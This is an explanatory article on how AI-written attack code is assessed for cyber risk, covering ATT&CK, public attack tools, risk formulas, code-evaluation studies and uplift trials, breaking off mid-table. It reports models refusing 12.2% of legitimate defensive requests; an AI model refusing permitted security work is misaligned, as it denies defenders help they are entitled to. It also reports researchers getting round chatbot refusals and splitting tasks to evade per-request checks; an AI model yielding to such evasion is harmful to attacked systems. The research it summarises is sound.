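# AI-written attack code and the assessment of cyber risk

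## Attack techniques, attacker skill and how cyber risk is calculated

AI-written attack code is software, written by a language model, for breaking into, spying on or damaging computer systems. A language model is an AI system that produces text, including program code. People wrote, sold and copied attack software for decades before language models existed, so the models' effect on cyber risk depends partly on factors unrelated to AI: which steps make up an attack, which of those steps take skill, and what an unskilled person could already download for free. Security specialists have a common vocabulary for the steps, a scale for ranking attackers and a simple calculation for the risk, and researchers who study AI-assisted attacks use all three.

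### The ATT&CK catalogue

An intrusion usually takes several steps. The attacker gets into a network, finds out what is there, obtains more passwords or privileges, moves to the machines that matter, and only then steals or destroys something. The usual names for these steps come from ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attacker behaviour maintained by MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation.

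*MITRE ATT&CK* (Strom, Applebaum and colleagues, 2018) describes a catalogue of attacker behaviour organised into tactics, techniques and procedures. A tactic is the attacker's aim at one stage of an attack. A technique is a way of achieving that aim, and a procedure is the specific form in which a real attacker has carried out a technique. In one of the paper's examples, an intruder has reached an office computer and wants to learn about the network around it. The tactic is Discovery, and the technique is System Network Configuration Discovery, which means looking up how the computer connects to that network. One procedure is to run a small program, built into Windows, that displays the network settings. Support staff run the same program when a connection fails, and it appears in the catalogue only because attackers have used it too. Another built-in tool gives the same information, so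 blocking or watching for the first one would not stop or detect every use of the technique.

MITRE created the first version of ATT&CK in 2013 for an internal research project in which one team imitated known attackers on a live part of the company's network while another team tried to detect them. The first public release, in May 2015, had 96 techniques under 9 tactics. The current version has 15 tactics, 227 techniques and 479 narrower sub-techniques for business networks, with separate catalogues for mobile devices and industrial control systems (MITRE, *Updates*, October 2026). Most older studies count 14 tactics because MITRE split one of them, Defense Evasion, in two only in spring 2026 (MITRE, *Updates*, April 2026).

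Defenders use ATT&CK to plan realistic tests, find gaps in their monitoring, compare security products and describe what a particular group of attackers tends to do. It has limits as a basis for calculating risk. The entries come mainly from public incident reports, according to MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions*, so they omit attacks that nobody detected or disclosed. The tactics have no fixed order, and an intrusion may skip several. Strom and colleagues warn against treating the catalogue as a checklist, since nobody can know in advance every procedure an attacker might use to carry out a technique. The fields they list for an entry include the systems affected, the privileges required, and ways to detect or prevent the technique. No field records how difficult the technique is or how often it works, a gap they do not dwell on.

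The number of techniques an attacker uses is a poor measure of danger. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, used the categories of the ATT&CK catalogue to sort the activity of 832 accounts that the AI developer Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber use. The number of techniques an account had used correlated only weakly (0.27, where 1 is a perfect correlation) with the risk score that the company's analysts gave it. All 13,873 actions they observed fitted an existing category, but the version of ATT&CK then in use had no entry for an AI system that links the steps of an attack and decides for itself what to do next. The October 2026 release adds AI-related techniques and an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government systems.

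### Public attack tools before language models

An ATT&CK entry describes a technique in prose. An attacker often needs a program or script (technique code) to carry it out. Such code was public for much of the catalogue well before language models could write it.

Some of it came from penetration testing, which means breaking into a client's systems with permission to find their weaknesses. Metasploit, a long-established framework for this work, finds and exploits vulnerabilities and then gives the tester an interactive connection to the compromised machine. More came from defenders' own test suites, which imitate an attacker so that an organisation can see whether its alarms go off. *SoK* (Zilberman, Puzis and colleagues, 2020) reviewed eleven open-source tools that can do this. The best known, Atomic Red Team, is a library of small tests that each correspond to an ATT&CK technique. Red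 Canary, the security company behind the library, says on its *Atomic Red Team* page that the tests run in under five minutes with minimal set-up. *Laccolith* (2023) reported that the library covered 11 tactics. By the time of *Bounty Hunter* (2025), it covered every tactic except Resource Development, the stage at which an attacker prepares tools and infrastructure. Caldera, another free platform, can string actions together automatically and has more than 1,700 of them for use after the initial break-in.

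Zilberman and colleagues recommend such tools partly because they let people without attack training run realistic tests. The tools save malicious users the same expertise. In 2018 the cyber security authorities of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States warned jointly that free attack tools were widely used by everyone from state-backed groups to amateurs. Their alert, CISA's *Publicly Available Tools Seen in Cyber Incidents Worldwide*, named five tools, including Mimikatz, which dates from 2007, has public source code and collects the passwords of people logged in to a Windows machine. An unknown attacker used Mimikatz in 2011 against DigiNotar, a Dutch company that vouched for the identity of websites, and DigiNotar filed for bankruptcy within a month. Mimikatz also helped the NotPetya ransomware spread through whole networks in 2017.

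Still, a public tool is not enough for a successful attack. The five tools in the alert are useful only to someone who has already broken in, and most of the test suites are likewise built on the assumption that a break-in has happened. Some suites work only if the user first switches off the antivirus software or already has administrator rights. Defenders can arrange this for a drill, but intruders have to find a way to do it. Because Mimikatz is so popular, most up-to-date antivirus products recognise its standard form, though attackers who can adapt it sometimes get past them. Much of the skill in using public tools lay in this kind of adaptation.

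Security people called attackers who lacked that skill "script kiddies", a rude name for those who ran other people's programs and could do little when those programs failed. The term also appears in a technical standard, OASIS's *STIX Version 2.0. Part 1*, which defines a common format for exchanging information about threats. Its skill scale, *6.11 Threat Actor Sophistication*, starts with people who run tools they do not understand. The next level, "minimal", is the script kiddie, who can make limited use of well-known programs and scripts. "Intermediate" attackers use existing toolkits proficiently and have roughly the computer skills of an IT professional. Attackers develop their own tools only at the "advanced" level. On this older view, the ability to write code separated the upper part of the scale from the lower. In theory, a language model that writes attack code on request blurs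 that line. Here, "less skilled attacker" means a person who could not write or adapt attack tools without help.

### Five levels of operational capacity

How dangerous an attacker is depends on money, time, colleagues and existing access as well as skill. In RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights*, Nevo, Lahav and colleagues (2024) combine these into one scale of "operational capacity". They designed it to help AI companies decide how well to guard their models against theft, and others have since applied it to cyberattacks in general.

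| Level | People and resources | Time | Budget | Typical operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateur attempts | One person with limited security expertise, no existing infrastructure | Several days | Up to $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers; untargeted mass attacks by more experienced ones |
| OC2: professional opportunistic efforts | One broadly capable person with some infrastructure | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Individual professional hackers; capable groups on low-priority targets |
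| OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced professionals with major attack infrastructure, or an insider with access | Several months | Up to $1 million | Well-known criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
| OC4: standard operations by leading institutions | 100 people from several professions, with state resources | A year | Up to $10 million | Many state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies |
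| OC5: top-priority operations by the top institutions | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | A handful of operations by the most capable states |

The levels describe operations, so an expert who sends the same crude attack to a million addresses is running an OC1 operation. Each level includes all the capabilities of the levels below it.

Nevo and colleagues asked security experts how feasible various attack methods were at each level against an average technology company, and condensed the answers into scores from 1 (low) to 5 (high). Attacking flaws that the software's maker has fixed but the victim has not updated scores 3 at OC1 and 4 at OC3. Finding and using a flaw that nobody has reported scores 1 at OC1, 2 at OC2 and 4 at OC3. Extending one's access after getting in scores 2 at OC1 and 5 at OC3. These scores are rough summaries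 of opinion from 2024, but they give a plausible picture of where amateurs had difficulty. Amateurs could often use what others had discovered, but fell behind when they had to discover something themselves or improvise inside an unfamiliar network.

The single scale is convenient but, as its authors acknowledge, simplified. This matters for AI-written code because a model can supply expertise and hours of work, which account for some of the distance between OC1 and OC3, but not an employee's access to the building or a government's legal protection. A lone amateur with a very good model is therefore hard to place on the scale, and the label "OC3" would overstate what that person can do.

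### The basic risk sum

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, calculate the risk from a given kind of attack as the damage to expect in a year. Four factors produce it:

expected yearly damage = number of attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × damage per success

As a hypothetical example, if 1,000 attackers each make 10 attempts a year, 2% of the attempts succeed and each success costs the victim $50,000, then 200 of the 10,000 attempts succeed and cause $10 million of damage. If the success rate rises to 3%, there are 300 successes and $15 million of damage. If the number of attackers also grows by half, to 1,500, damage reaches $22.5 million. Because the factors multiply, moderate increases in several of them can greatly increase the total. Raising all four by half would bring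 it to about $51 million, five times the starting figure.

The same arithmetic shows that a large increase in attackers can add little damage. Suppose that new tools double the number of attackers from the original 1,000, but that the newcomers are less skilled. They also make 10 attempts each, but only 0.5% of these succeed, and each success does $20,000 of damage. The newcomers add 50 successes and $1 million of damage, so doubling the number of attackers raises total damage by only 10%. Because applying one average to all attackers can mislead, Murray and colleagues build nine separate models, each for a particular level of attacker, kind of target and type of attack. In each model, they first estimate a baseline, the risk when attackers get no meaningful help from AI, and then re-estimate the factors for attackers who have it. Researchers call the difference uplift.

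Multiplying the factors also means that the risk is zero if any factor is zero. That is right for a forecast of damage, since an attack does no harm if nobody launches it, but it does not suit every purpose. Guru and colleagues wanted to decide which accounts deserved attention, so they added their components instead. Under a multiplying formula, a person who had built working malware but had no known victim would have scored zero.

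The risk calculation uses ATT&CK to estimate the attacker's chance of success. Murray and colleagues estimate how likely the attacker is to succeed at each relevant tactic, and count the whole attack as a success only if every required tactic succeeds. One hard tactic can therefore keep the overall chance of success low, however easy the others are. They also considered mapping every route through a typical victim's network, but decided that no single network was typical and that data at that level of detail was too sparse.

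Attacker skill and the supply of tools affect all four factors. Free, usable tools raise the number of attackers by bringing in people who could not have attempted an attack before. They also save preparation time, which raises the number of attempts. In some models, Murray and colleagues capture this second effect by setting the success rate of the preparatory tactics, Reconnaissance and Resource Development, at 100% and counting failed preparation as fewer attempts. The quality of preparation still affects the later steps, where a tool that suits the target is more likely to succeed. Skill also affects damage, because more capable attackers can take on larger and better-defended victims. Two pairs of the nine models differ only in target size, so that the researchers can see whether AI makes larger targets feasible.

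Easy code generation could therefore increase every term of the sum at once, which is why it should be taken seriously. Whether it does depends on how often a lack of code was stopping attackers. Code that duplicates a free tool changes little, and several common ways into a system require hardly any code. In a later RAND report, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, experts judged that even OC1 attackers could exploit exposed passwords and misconfigured systems and deceive staff, mainly because of defenders' lapses. Generated code could matter more where an attack needs something that no public tool provides in usable form, such as a program adapted to one victim's systems, and the attacker could not have written it.

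## What it means for a model to write working attack code

A language model learns to program from large amounts of public text and software. This material includes a lot about documented attack techniques, such as the ATT&CK catalogue, incident reports, and ready-made code in public test suites. A model asked to write code for one of these techniques therefore usually has to produce a new version of something that people have already described and often already programmed.

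Much of this code also resembles ordinary system administration. Administrators write scripts to list user accounts, copy files between machines and schedule jobs, and intruders want to do the same things. Both use PowerShell, a scripting language built into Windows. In *The Power of Words*, Liguori, Marescalco and colleagues (2024) trained three small code models to turn English descriptions into PowerShell attack commands. They assembled only 1,127 attack commands but had almost 90,000 samples of general PowerShell. Training first on the general samples improved two of the three models, mainly when the later training on attack commands was short.

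Models can also correct many of their own mistakes. A program that fails usually produces an error message, and the user can paste it back to the model and get a revised version, repeating this until the program runs. This particularly helps script kiddies, because the user doesn't need to understand the message or the revision. But if a script runs to the end and does the wrong thing, there is no error message, and somebody has to notice the fault before the model can correct it.

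### Four meanings of "working"

People who say a model has written working attack code may mean that the code runs, that it does what the technique describes, that it works on a defended machine, or that it advances a real attack. Each claim is harder to establish than the one before, and evidence for one is not evidence for the next. A harmless script that lists details of a computer, such as its operating system version, memory and installed updates, can illustrate these differences. ATT&CK classifies this activity as System Information Discovery.

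A script counts as running if it finishes without an error. It passes this test even if it prints a blank page or lists the logged-in user's preferences instead of the computer's settings.

The script must list the right settings correctly to do what the technique describes. Someone has to check the list against the machine, and a novice may not know what a correct list looks like.

A script can fail in more ways on a defended machine. The organisation may allow only approved scripts, the user's account may lack permission to read some of the settings, or security software may stop the script or alert the staff. The settings script would probably still work, because support staff gather the same information every day. A program that collects passwords is much less likely to work, because antivirus products scan for such programs. Success with a mild technique is therefore weak evidence that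 an aggressive one would work.

Even a script that passes all these tests may not advance an attack. A list of settings is useful only to an intruder who is already on the machine, can get the list off it and can tell from the list what to do next. Windows also has built-in tools that display much of the same information. If the intruder could have used one of those, the script adds nothing to what they could already do.

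### Code that runs and code that behaves correctly

Early studies mostly tested whether the code ran. In *From Text to MITRE Techniques* (2023), Charan, Chunduri and colleagues got ChatGPT to write code for the ten techniques most common in malware in 2022, including System Information Discovery, and compared its performance with that of Google's chatbot Bard. The security company Picus had identified these techniques by analysing more than 500,000 malicious files. Both chatbots refused at first, but the researchers got round the refusals. They ran the programs in a sandbox, an isolated environment for untrusted software, and fed the errors back until the code worked.

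By 2023, a general-purpose chatbot could supply code that ran for the most common attack techniques. Charan and colleagues also conclude that the technology lets script kiddies develop customised tools, but their experiment cannot show this. Security researchers wrote the requests and judged the results, no novice took part, and nobody measured what the same person could have done with free tools.

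Running and inspecting every program takes time, so many researchers preferred an automatic score of how closely the generated code resembled a reference version written by a person. One common score, BLEU, counts the short sequences of words that the two versions share. Another, edit distance, counts the single-character changes needed to turn one version into the other. In *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?*, Liguori, Improta and colleagues (2022) compared 23 automatic scores with their own reading of code written by two models trained on public attack programs.

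Their harmless examples show why similarity to a reference solution is a misleading measure of whether code works. In one, the model has to write a line that checks whether a number is odd. A version that differs from the reference by a single character checks whether the number is even, yet it scores 0.94 out of 1 on edit distance. In another, two correct ways of comparing two pieces of text score only 0.47 against each other.

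The apparent success rate also depended heavily on the choice of score. The researchers judged 59% of the Python snippets correct, while the automatic scores for the same snippets ranged from 5% to 91%. For assembly, a language close to the processor's own instructions, they judged 53% correct and the scores ranged from 17% to 87%. One of the 23 measures was whether the code compiled, meaning that it followed the grammar of the language. Code can compile and still fail to run, and 72% of the wrong assembly snippets and 79% of the wrong Python ones compiled.

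A better approach is to compare what the generated code and the reference do. Cotroneo, Foggia and colleagues (2023), in *Automating the Correctness Assessment of AI-generated Code for Security Contexts*, built a tool that simulates both from the same starting state and checks whether they have the same effects. They tested it on assembly code from five models by correlating its assessments with those of three human evaluators.

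| Way of judging a snippet | Correlation with human judgement |
|---|---|
| Whether it compiles | 0.43 |
| BLEU-4 | 0.56 |
| Exact match with the reference | 0.59 |
| ChatGPT's comparison with the reference | 0.64 |
| Edit distance | 0.69 |
| Simulated behaviour | 0.84 |

The tool was somewhat too strict. In nearly all its disagreements with the evaluators, it rejected snippets that they accepted, for instance because the model had done the job using a different storage location in the processor. Whether two pieces of code have "the same behaviour" therefore depends on which effects are judged to matter, and that can be difficult to decide for anything longer than a few instructions.

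The PowerShell study ran its generated commands on a Windows 10 virtual machine, a computer simulated in software. Liguori and colleagues recorded what each command did to files, network connections and system settings, and compared this with what the reference command did. The text scores were poor, with BLEU at 22% or less, but all three models scored about 88% on behaviour. ChatGPT, which had no special training for the task, scored only 7% on BLEU but 83% on behaviour, so the text score badly understated its ability.

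This is fair evidence that models in 2024 could write short attack commands that did roughly what the descriptions asked. The 88% measures overlap between recorded events, not the share of commands that succeeded, because a command could reproduce most of the routine events and miss the one that mattered. The commands were also brief, averaging about 15 words and symbols, and many of them just called existing attack tools that the researchers had already installed. The researchers had also switched off the antivirus software and the firewall, so the experiment did not test attacks on defended machines.

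Researchers have since begun to test other kinds of attack code by how it behaves. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Obfuscated XSS Payloads for Machine Learning-Based Detection* (2026) deals with cross-site scripting, in which an attacker plants code in a web page. A tiny change can make such code harmless even though it still looks plausible, so the researchers ran their samples in a browser and compared the effects with those of the originals.

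### Defended machines

Evidence that generated code gets past defences is much thinner. *MalGEN* (2025) submitted generated samples to VirusTotal, a service that scans files with more than 75 antivirus engines. On average, only 3.8% to 7.1% of the engines flagged a sample, depending on the model that wrote it. But the engines scanned files, while security software on a real machine can also watch what a program does once it starts. *MalGEN* rightly warns that a low detection rate does not mean a sample is harmless. Nor does it show that the sample is effective, since a program that achieves very little may also attract few flags.

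Writing code that works reliably in unfamiliar environments is a separate problem. Netskope's *The Future of Malware is LLM-powered* reports a security company's tests in which GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4 failed to produce reliable code for detecting a virtual machine, which malware may do to avoid analysis. In preliminary tests, GPT-5 produced much more reliable code. It was also less likely to comply with the testers' requests. According to TechRadar's *Experts tried to get AI to create malicious security threats*, it tended to return safer, non-malicious alternatives. The failures of GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4 are weak evidence about current models, which are several generations newer.

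None of these studies shows that generated code advanced a real attack. Evidence for that has to come from captured malware and investigated incidents.

### Automated adversary emulation

Defenders have good reason to want working attack code. In adversary emulation, a security team tests an organisation's defences by imitating a particular group of attackers. The team needs a plan that turns a written account of an intrusion into a sequence of commands for its own test network. Experts take a long time to write these plans.

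Choi, Lee and colleagues automated the whole process in *Fully Automated End-to-End Adversary Emulation* (July 2026). A language model drafts the plan from an incident report, Caldera runs it, and the model tries to repair the steps that fail. They tested the system on 11 reports from South Korea's internet security agency about real intrusions, averaging about 41 pages each. The target was an isolated laboratory network of up to three Windows machines. Four commercial models each made five attempts at every report.

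Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the best results overall. Its plans averaged 27 steps, of which 69.6% ran at the first attempt and 84.2% after up to three rounds of repair. The final rate ranged from 69% to 96% depending on the report. Gemini 2.5 Pro had a slightly higher final rate, 87.9%, but its plans were only half as long. About 74% of the techniques in Claude's plans appeared in the original report, but the plans included only 52% of the techniques the report described. Claude had combined some of the missing techniques with other steps.

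The model repaired 156 of 476 failed steps, or about a third. It fixed 61% of the failures caused by a missing file, path or network resource, and 41% of those caused by faulty syntax, but only 27% of those caused by missing permissions or the failure of an earlier step. Feeding errors back thus worked better when the command itself was wrong than when it lacked permissions or depended on a step that had failed. Failures of the latter kind should be more common on a well-defended network.

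Comparing Claude with AURORA, an earlier emulation system that builds its plans from a library of 5,555 ready-made actions, helps show how much generated code adds to existing tools. On ten reports from AURORA's own test set, 60.7% of AURORA's steps ran. Of the commands Claude wrote from scratch, 32.9% succeeded at first and 65.2% after repair, slightly more than with the library. Claude's first-attempt rate was less than half its rate on the Korean reports, probably, as Choi and colleagues suggest, because AURORA's reports are much shorter and less detailed. Claude did best when people had already spelled out most of the attack in the report.

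A step could run without doing what its technique describes, because the system let the model substitute a placeholder where a real command was impossible. The researchers had also given the model a description of the laboratory network, including its addresses and user accounts. An intruder would have to discover these, although an agent that explores a network for itself might do so. The researchers had also disabled the antivirus software. They call the machines adequately secured because the machines passed 91% of the items on a government checklist, but few security teams would consider the network defended, since the failed items included recent security updates, antivirus software on one machine and the firewall on the other two.

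A high success rate per step also does not imply a high success rate for the whole attack. If an intrusion needed all 27 steps to work, and each had an independent 84% chance, it would succeed about 1% of the time. In the experiment, a step corresponding to the attacker's final goal, usually data theft, ran for all 11 reports. That suggests the final step did not depend on most of the others, which is easier to arrange when the network is known in advance.

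The system is still useful to defenders, because a test that reproduces half of an attacker's techniques is better than no test. Each plan took a little over three minutes and $0.35 in model fees to prepare and repair. The researchers contrast this with a well-known public library that released only 14 hand-made scenarios between 2019 and 2025. That comparison overstates their system's advantage, because the number of scenarios an organisation publishes doesn't measure how long each one took to write.

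### Dual use and refusals

Attack code is dual-use, meaning that the same program can serve an attacker or a defender. The request is often identical too, which makes it hard for a model to decide whom to help. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (Linder, Segal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who asks a model to search a private program for common security flaws. The person may own the program and want to fix it, or may be preparing a break-in. Asking about the purpose does not help much, because an attacker can lie. In one of the paper's tests, three leading models refused one request and carried out another that asked for the same actions, only because the introductions differed.

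They propose judging a request by its content rather than its stated purpose. The criteria are how much of an attack the answer would carry out, how much harm the attack could do, how much expertise the answer contains, how much it would help a defender, and how often legitimate users ask for such things. The settings script would presumably pass easily, since it completes little of any attack and administrators need it constantly, but a request to find a flaw, write code that exploits it and use that code against strangers' systems would not. For requests between these two, the framework leaves each developer to decide how much risk to accept. Its ratings are expert judgement, as its authors say, and different experts could draw the line in different places.

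Drawing the line too strictly blocks legitimate defensive work. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,390 requests from an American student competition in which teams defend live systems against professional attackers. Every request was legitimate, yet the models refused 12.2% of them, counting evasive or uselessly vague answers as refusals. They refused 30.5% of requests that contained attack vocabulary such as "exploit" or "payload", and 11.2% of the rest. They most often refused requests to secure a system (43.8%) and to analyse malware (34.3%), and refused no requests to analyse logs. When users said they had authorisation, the models refused 21.8% of requests, against 11.6% otherwise, possibly because attackers so often say the same. The three models dated from 2024, so the percentages are probably out of date, but the underlying difficulty remains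 because defenders have to use some of the same language as attackers.

It is hard to say how often models refuse truly malicious requests. *A Validated Prompt Bank for Malicious Code Generation* (Young and Moody, 2026) summarises earlier tests. In one test set, eleven models refused an average of only 28.7% of requests. In another, the refusal rate fell from about 61% to 40% when testers disguised the requests. *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* (Young and Moody, 2026) reviews 13 such test sets and concludes that their refusal rates are not comparable. The sets range from 100 to 12,662 requests, and differ in the type of request and the method of counting refusals.

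Many of them also mix requests for runnable code with requests for explanations, although code may be ready to use while an explanation still needs someone able to apply it. In unpublished work that the review cites, 13 coding models refused nearly all requests for harmful explanations but complied much more often when asked for the corresponding code. The gap ranged from 4.5 to 71.8 percentage points. A model that declines to discuss an attack may therefore still write the program. Blocking both would be a poor remedy, because teaching, research and defence all depend on open discussion of how attacks work.

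Refusals probably work best against people who ask directly and give up when the answer is no. They can also slow down more persistent users, as some participants in trials with novices found. Both effects lower the number of attackers and attempts in the risk sum. Refusals do much less to stop someone who can choose a model with weaker safeguards or who already has the code from a public library.

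Models also tend to judge each request on its own when deciding whether to refuse. Linder and colleagues warn that an attacker can divide a task into parts that each look harmless, and that even a perfect rule for single requests would miss the combined effect. They recommend adding controls that apply across many requests. Anthropic bans accounts for malicious cyber use, a measure that does not depend on refusing any single request.

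## Uplift: what AI adds to a person's own ability

Uplift is the difference AI makes to a person's results. A model that writes working attack code does not make its users more dangerous if they could have done as well without it. Measuring uplift therefore means comparing people who have AI with similar people who do not.

Organisations use the word "uplift" inconsistently. Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) point out in *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* that RAND has counted any improvement in human performance from access to AI, while the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) asks how malicious people might use AI for harmful tasks. OpenAI has used the word for the improvement from one version of a model to the next, which involves no human user. Uplift figures from OpenAI and RAND may therefore measure different things.

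The standard way to measure uplift in people is a randomised controlled trial. Researchers assign participants to two groups at random, give only one group access to AI, and compare the results. Random assignment matters because people who choose to use AI may differ in skill or enthusiasm from people who don't.

### The choice of baseline

The size of the uplift depends on what the people without AI are allowed to use. Suppose 30% of novices can complete some task with a new model. The other success rates in this table are also invented.

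| What novices have without the new model | Success rate | Absolute uplift | Relative uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tools and no internet | 1% | 29 percentage points | 30 times |
| Web search | 10% | 20 points | 3 times |
| Web search and public attack tools | 20% | 10 points | 1.5 times |
| All of these and last year's model | 25% | 5 points | 1.2 times |

Comparing AI users with people who have no tools exaggerates what AI adds, because real attackers have the internet. Some trials use web search as the baseline. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) define uplift as doing better than with internet-only resources. This baseline is more realistic, but a novice who searches for a few hours may never find the free attack tools that script kiddies already use. For less skilled attackers, the most informative baseline is everything they could use without AI, including public tools and services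 they can buy.

Comparing a new model with last year's is the right way for a developer to judge whether releasing it would add to what attackers already have, but it is a poor way to judge the total effect of AI. If each of five successive models adds 5 points of uplift, no single release looks alarming, but together they add 25. One expert interviewed for *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) called this the "boiling frog" problem.

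The baseline also rises when other developers release models. AISI found that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download), did about as well on AISI's short cyber tasks as the most cyber-capable models released four months earlier. On those tasks, withholding the leading models from attackers would have gained defenders only about four months.

Even a well-chosen baseline can be hard to maintain during a trial. In a drug trial, patients in the comparison group usually can't get the drug, but participants told to use only the internet can easily open a chatbot. If they do, the measured uplift will be too small. The experts interviewed by Paskov and colleagues suggested restricted laptops, blocked websites and an "amnesty" at the end, when participants can admit to cheating without penalty so that researchers can exclude their results.

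Relative and absolute uplift can also give different impressions of the same result. If AI raises the chance of success from 0.1% to 0.4%, the relative uplift is four times, but attackers gain only three extra successes per 1,000 attempts. A rise from 50% to 70% is a relative uplift of only 1.4 times, but it adds 200 successes per 1,000 attempts. A ratio is therefore of little use for estimating damage unless the starting rate is known.

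### Capable models and unsuccessful users

Uplift differs from a model's own ability. One measure of that ability, used by AISI, is the time horizon, which is the length of the tasks a model can complete, judged by how long human experts would need for them. In February 2026, AISI estimated that leading models' time horizon on cyber tasks, at 80% reliability, had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

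A person who uses such a model as a chatbot still has to ask useful questions, follow the advice correctly and notice when it is wrong. Two biology trials illustrate how much this can matter. Zhang and colleagues gave 57 novices biology tasks to do on a computer, and those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, according to *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026). *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* describes a trial of practical laboratory work with 153 novices. Only 5.2% of those with AI completed the whole workflow, against 6.6% of those with the internet.

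This gap should be narrower for cyberattacks, which take place on computers and need no manual skill. But a chatbot's user still has to run the code, understand the result and decide what to do next. Even a fairly weak model can provide uplift if it gets someone past the one step where they were stuck.

### The RAND trial

The most direct evidence about less skilled attackers comes from a randomised trial that AISI commissioned from RAND, reported in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026). The trial tested 157 participants between September 2025 and January 2026, half of them with access to AI. The models included OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

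Participants attempted capture-the-flag challenges, security exercises in which players prove success by retrieving a hidden string. The challenges covered network operations, breaking into operating systems, and finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, and formed three attack chains, each representing a complete operation. The researchers compared novices with "technical" participants, some of whom had a background in cybersecurity. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) adds that participants used the models as chatbots and had eight hours for the harder challenges.

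Almost nobody completed the harder chains, with or without AI. On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among technical participants. Novices who completed a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI, and technical participants 1.4 times faster.

These differences are suggestive at best. A result is statistically significant if chance alone would rarely produce a difference so large, by convention less than 5% of the time. Aguirre and colleagues describe the uplift in completing the chains as generally insignificant for both skill levels, and the differences in speed were also insignificant. The speed figures also cover only people who finished. If AI helped some slower novices to finish who otherwise would not have, they would lower the AI group's average speed, and the figure would understate the benefit.

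Suppose that 40% of people complete the easiest chain without AI. By a rough calculation, a trial of this size, with about 78 people in each group, would have an 80% chance of detecting an effect if AI raised the completion rate by about 22 percentage points. If half the participants were novices, an analysis of novices alone would need a gain of about 31 points for the same chance. Smaller gains are detectable when the starting rate is lower. From 5%, the required gains would be about 14 points for all participants and 22 for novices alone.

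On the same assumptions, with a 40% starting rate, the 18-point gain for novices has a margin of error of about 22 points, so the true effect could be anything from a slight loss to a gain of 40 points. If the true gain were 18 points, little more than a third of such trials would find a statistically significant effect. Detecting that gain reliably would take about 120 novices per group, and detecting a 5-point gain among technical participants would take about 1,500 per group.

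The apparent advantage of novices over technical participants is even less certain, because it is a difference between two imprecise estimates. Aguirre and colleagues say it may reflect the "skill-levelling" seen in other studies, where AI helps the least skilled most. Hack The Box, a company that runs hacking exercises and sells security training, offers some contrary evidence. When it compared AI-assisted teams with human-only teams, the advantage from AI was greatest on challenges of medium difficulty, at 3.89 times. The company also warns that entry-level users may be unable to check or direct the AI's work. However, the teams were not randomly assigned, so the AI-assisted ones may have been more skilled to begin with.

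AI helped the novices in RAND's trial most with the first questions in each chain, but it did not get many of them through the harder chains. Aguirre and colleagues call this early help "onboarding" uplift, meaning that the model gave people some basic skills or the motivation to continue. In the risk sum, this kind of help would mainly raise the number of people who attempt an attack and how long they persist.

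Refusals reduced the help participants received. Half of those with AI access had at least one request refused, and about 16 people (40% of those refused) needed three or more follow-ups. The trial therefore measured the models together with their safeguards. An attacker using an equally capable model with weaker safeguards might have gained more.

### Meta's employee study

An earlier study, *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2024), found a similar pattern with a much weaker model. It tested 62 volunteers from Meta's staff, half of them experts in offensive security and half technical people without that expertise. Each volunteer spent an hour on a hacking challenge with search engines but no language model, then an hour on a different challenge of similar difficulty with Llama 3 405B, Meta's largest model at the time. Each challenge had four phases: exploring the network,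 identifying a vulnerability, exploiting it and gaining full control of the machine.

The novices completed 39 phases with the model and 32 without it, which Meta reported as a relative uplift of 22%. The 31 novices had four phases each, or 124 in total, so the share completed rose from about 26% to 31%, an absolute gain of less than 6 percentage points. Novices who reached the same point both times were also about nine minutes faster per phase with the model. Experts completed 6% fewer phases with the model. Neither difference in completion was significant, and no novice finished all four phases in either hour.

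The design makes even these modest differences hard to interpret. Everyone used the model in the second hour, so the novices could have improved because they had just practised, or the experts could have done worse because they were tired. Having half the volunteers use the model first would have removed much of this problem. Some volunteers may also have been rushing to other meetings, and one waited for the model to finish its long answers because the researchers were watching. The challenges came from the three easiest of the site's ten difficulty levels.

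Wan and colleagues call the uplift "negligible" in their main text, but write in their appendix that "sound conclusions cannot be drawn" about whether the model, chance or bias caused the difference. The more careful statement in the appendix is right, because the study could detect only large effects.

The volunteers' opinions of the model were more favourable than their results. Of the 31 novices, 22 felt they had learned faster or more efficiently with it. But the volunteers' opinions had almost no correlation with how much faster they had worked, so an attacker who says that AI helped may be a poor judge of the benefit.

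### A student with an AI agent

*Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (Schachner and Wachter, 2026) studied a single novice over almost a year. The novice, one of the two authors, was a computer science student with about six years' experience of running IT systems but almost none of hacking. She used an agent (a model that runs commands, reads the results and chooses its next action), mostly with Claude Haiku 3.5 and Sonnet 3.7. After practising on other challenges, she attempted five from an Austrian national competition. The researchers compared her results with those of 29 people who had tried the same competition, although few of them reported on every challenge.

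| Challenge | Others who solved it | Student's hours | Others' average hours | Student's attempts | Others' average attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CorpoFeed (beginner) | 16 of 18 | 7 | 1.8 | 19 | 4.4 |
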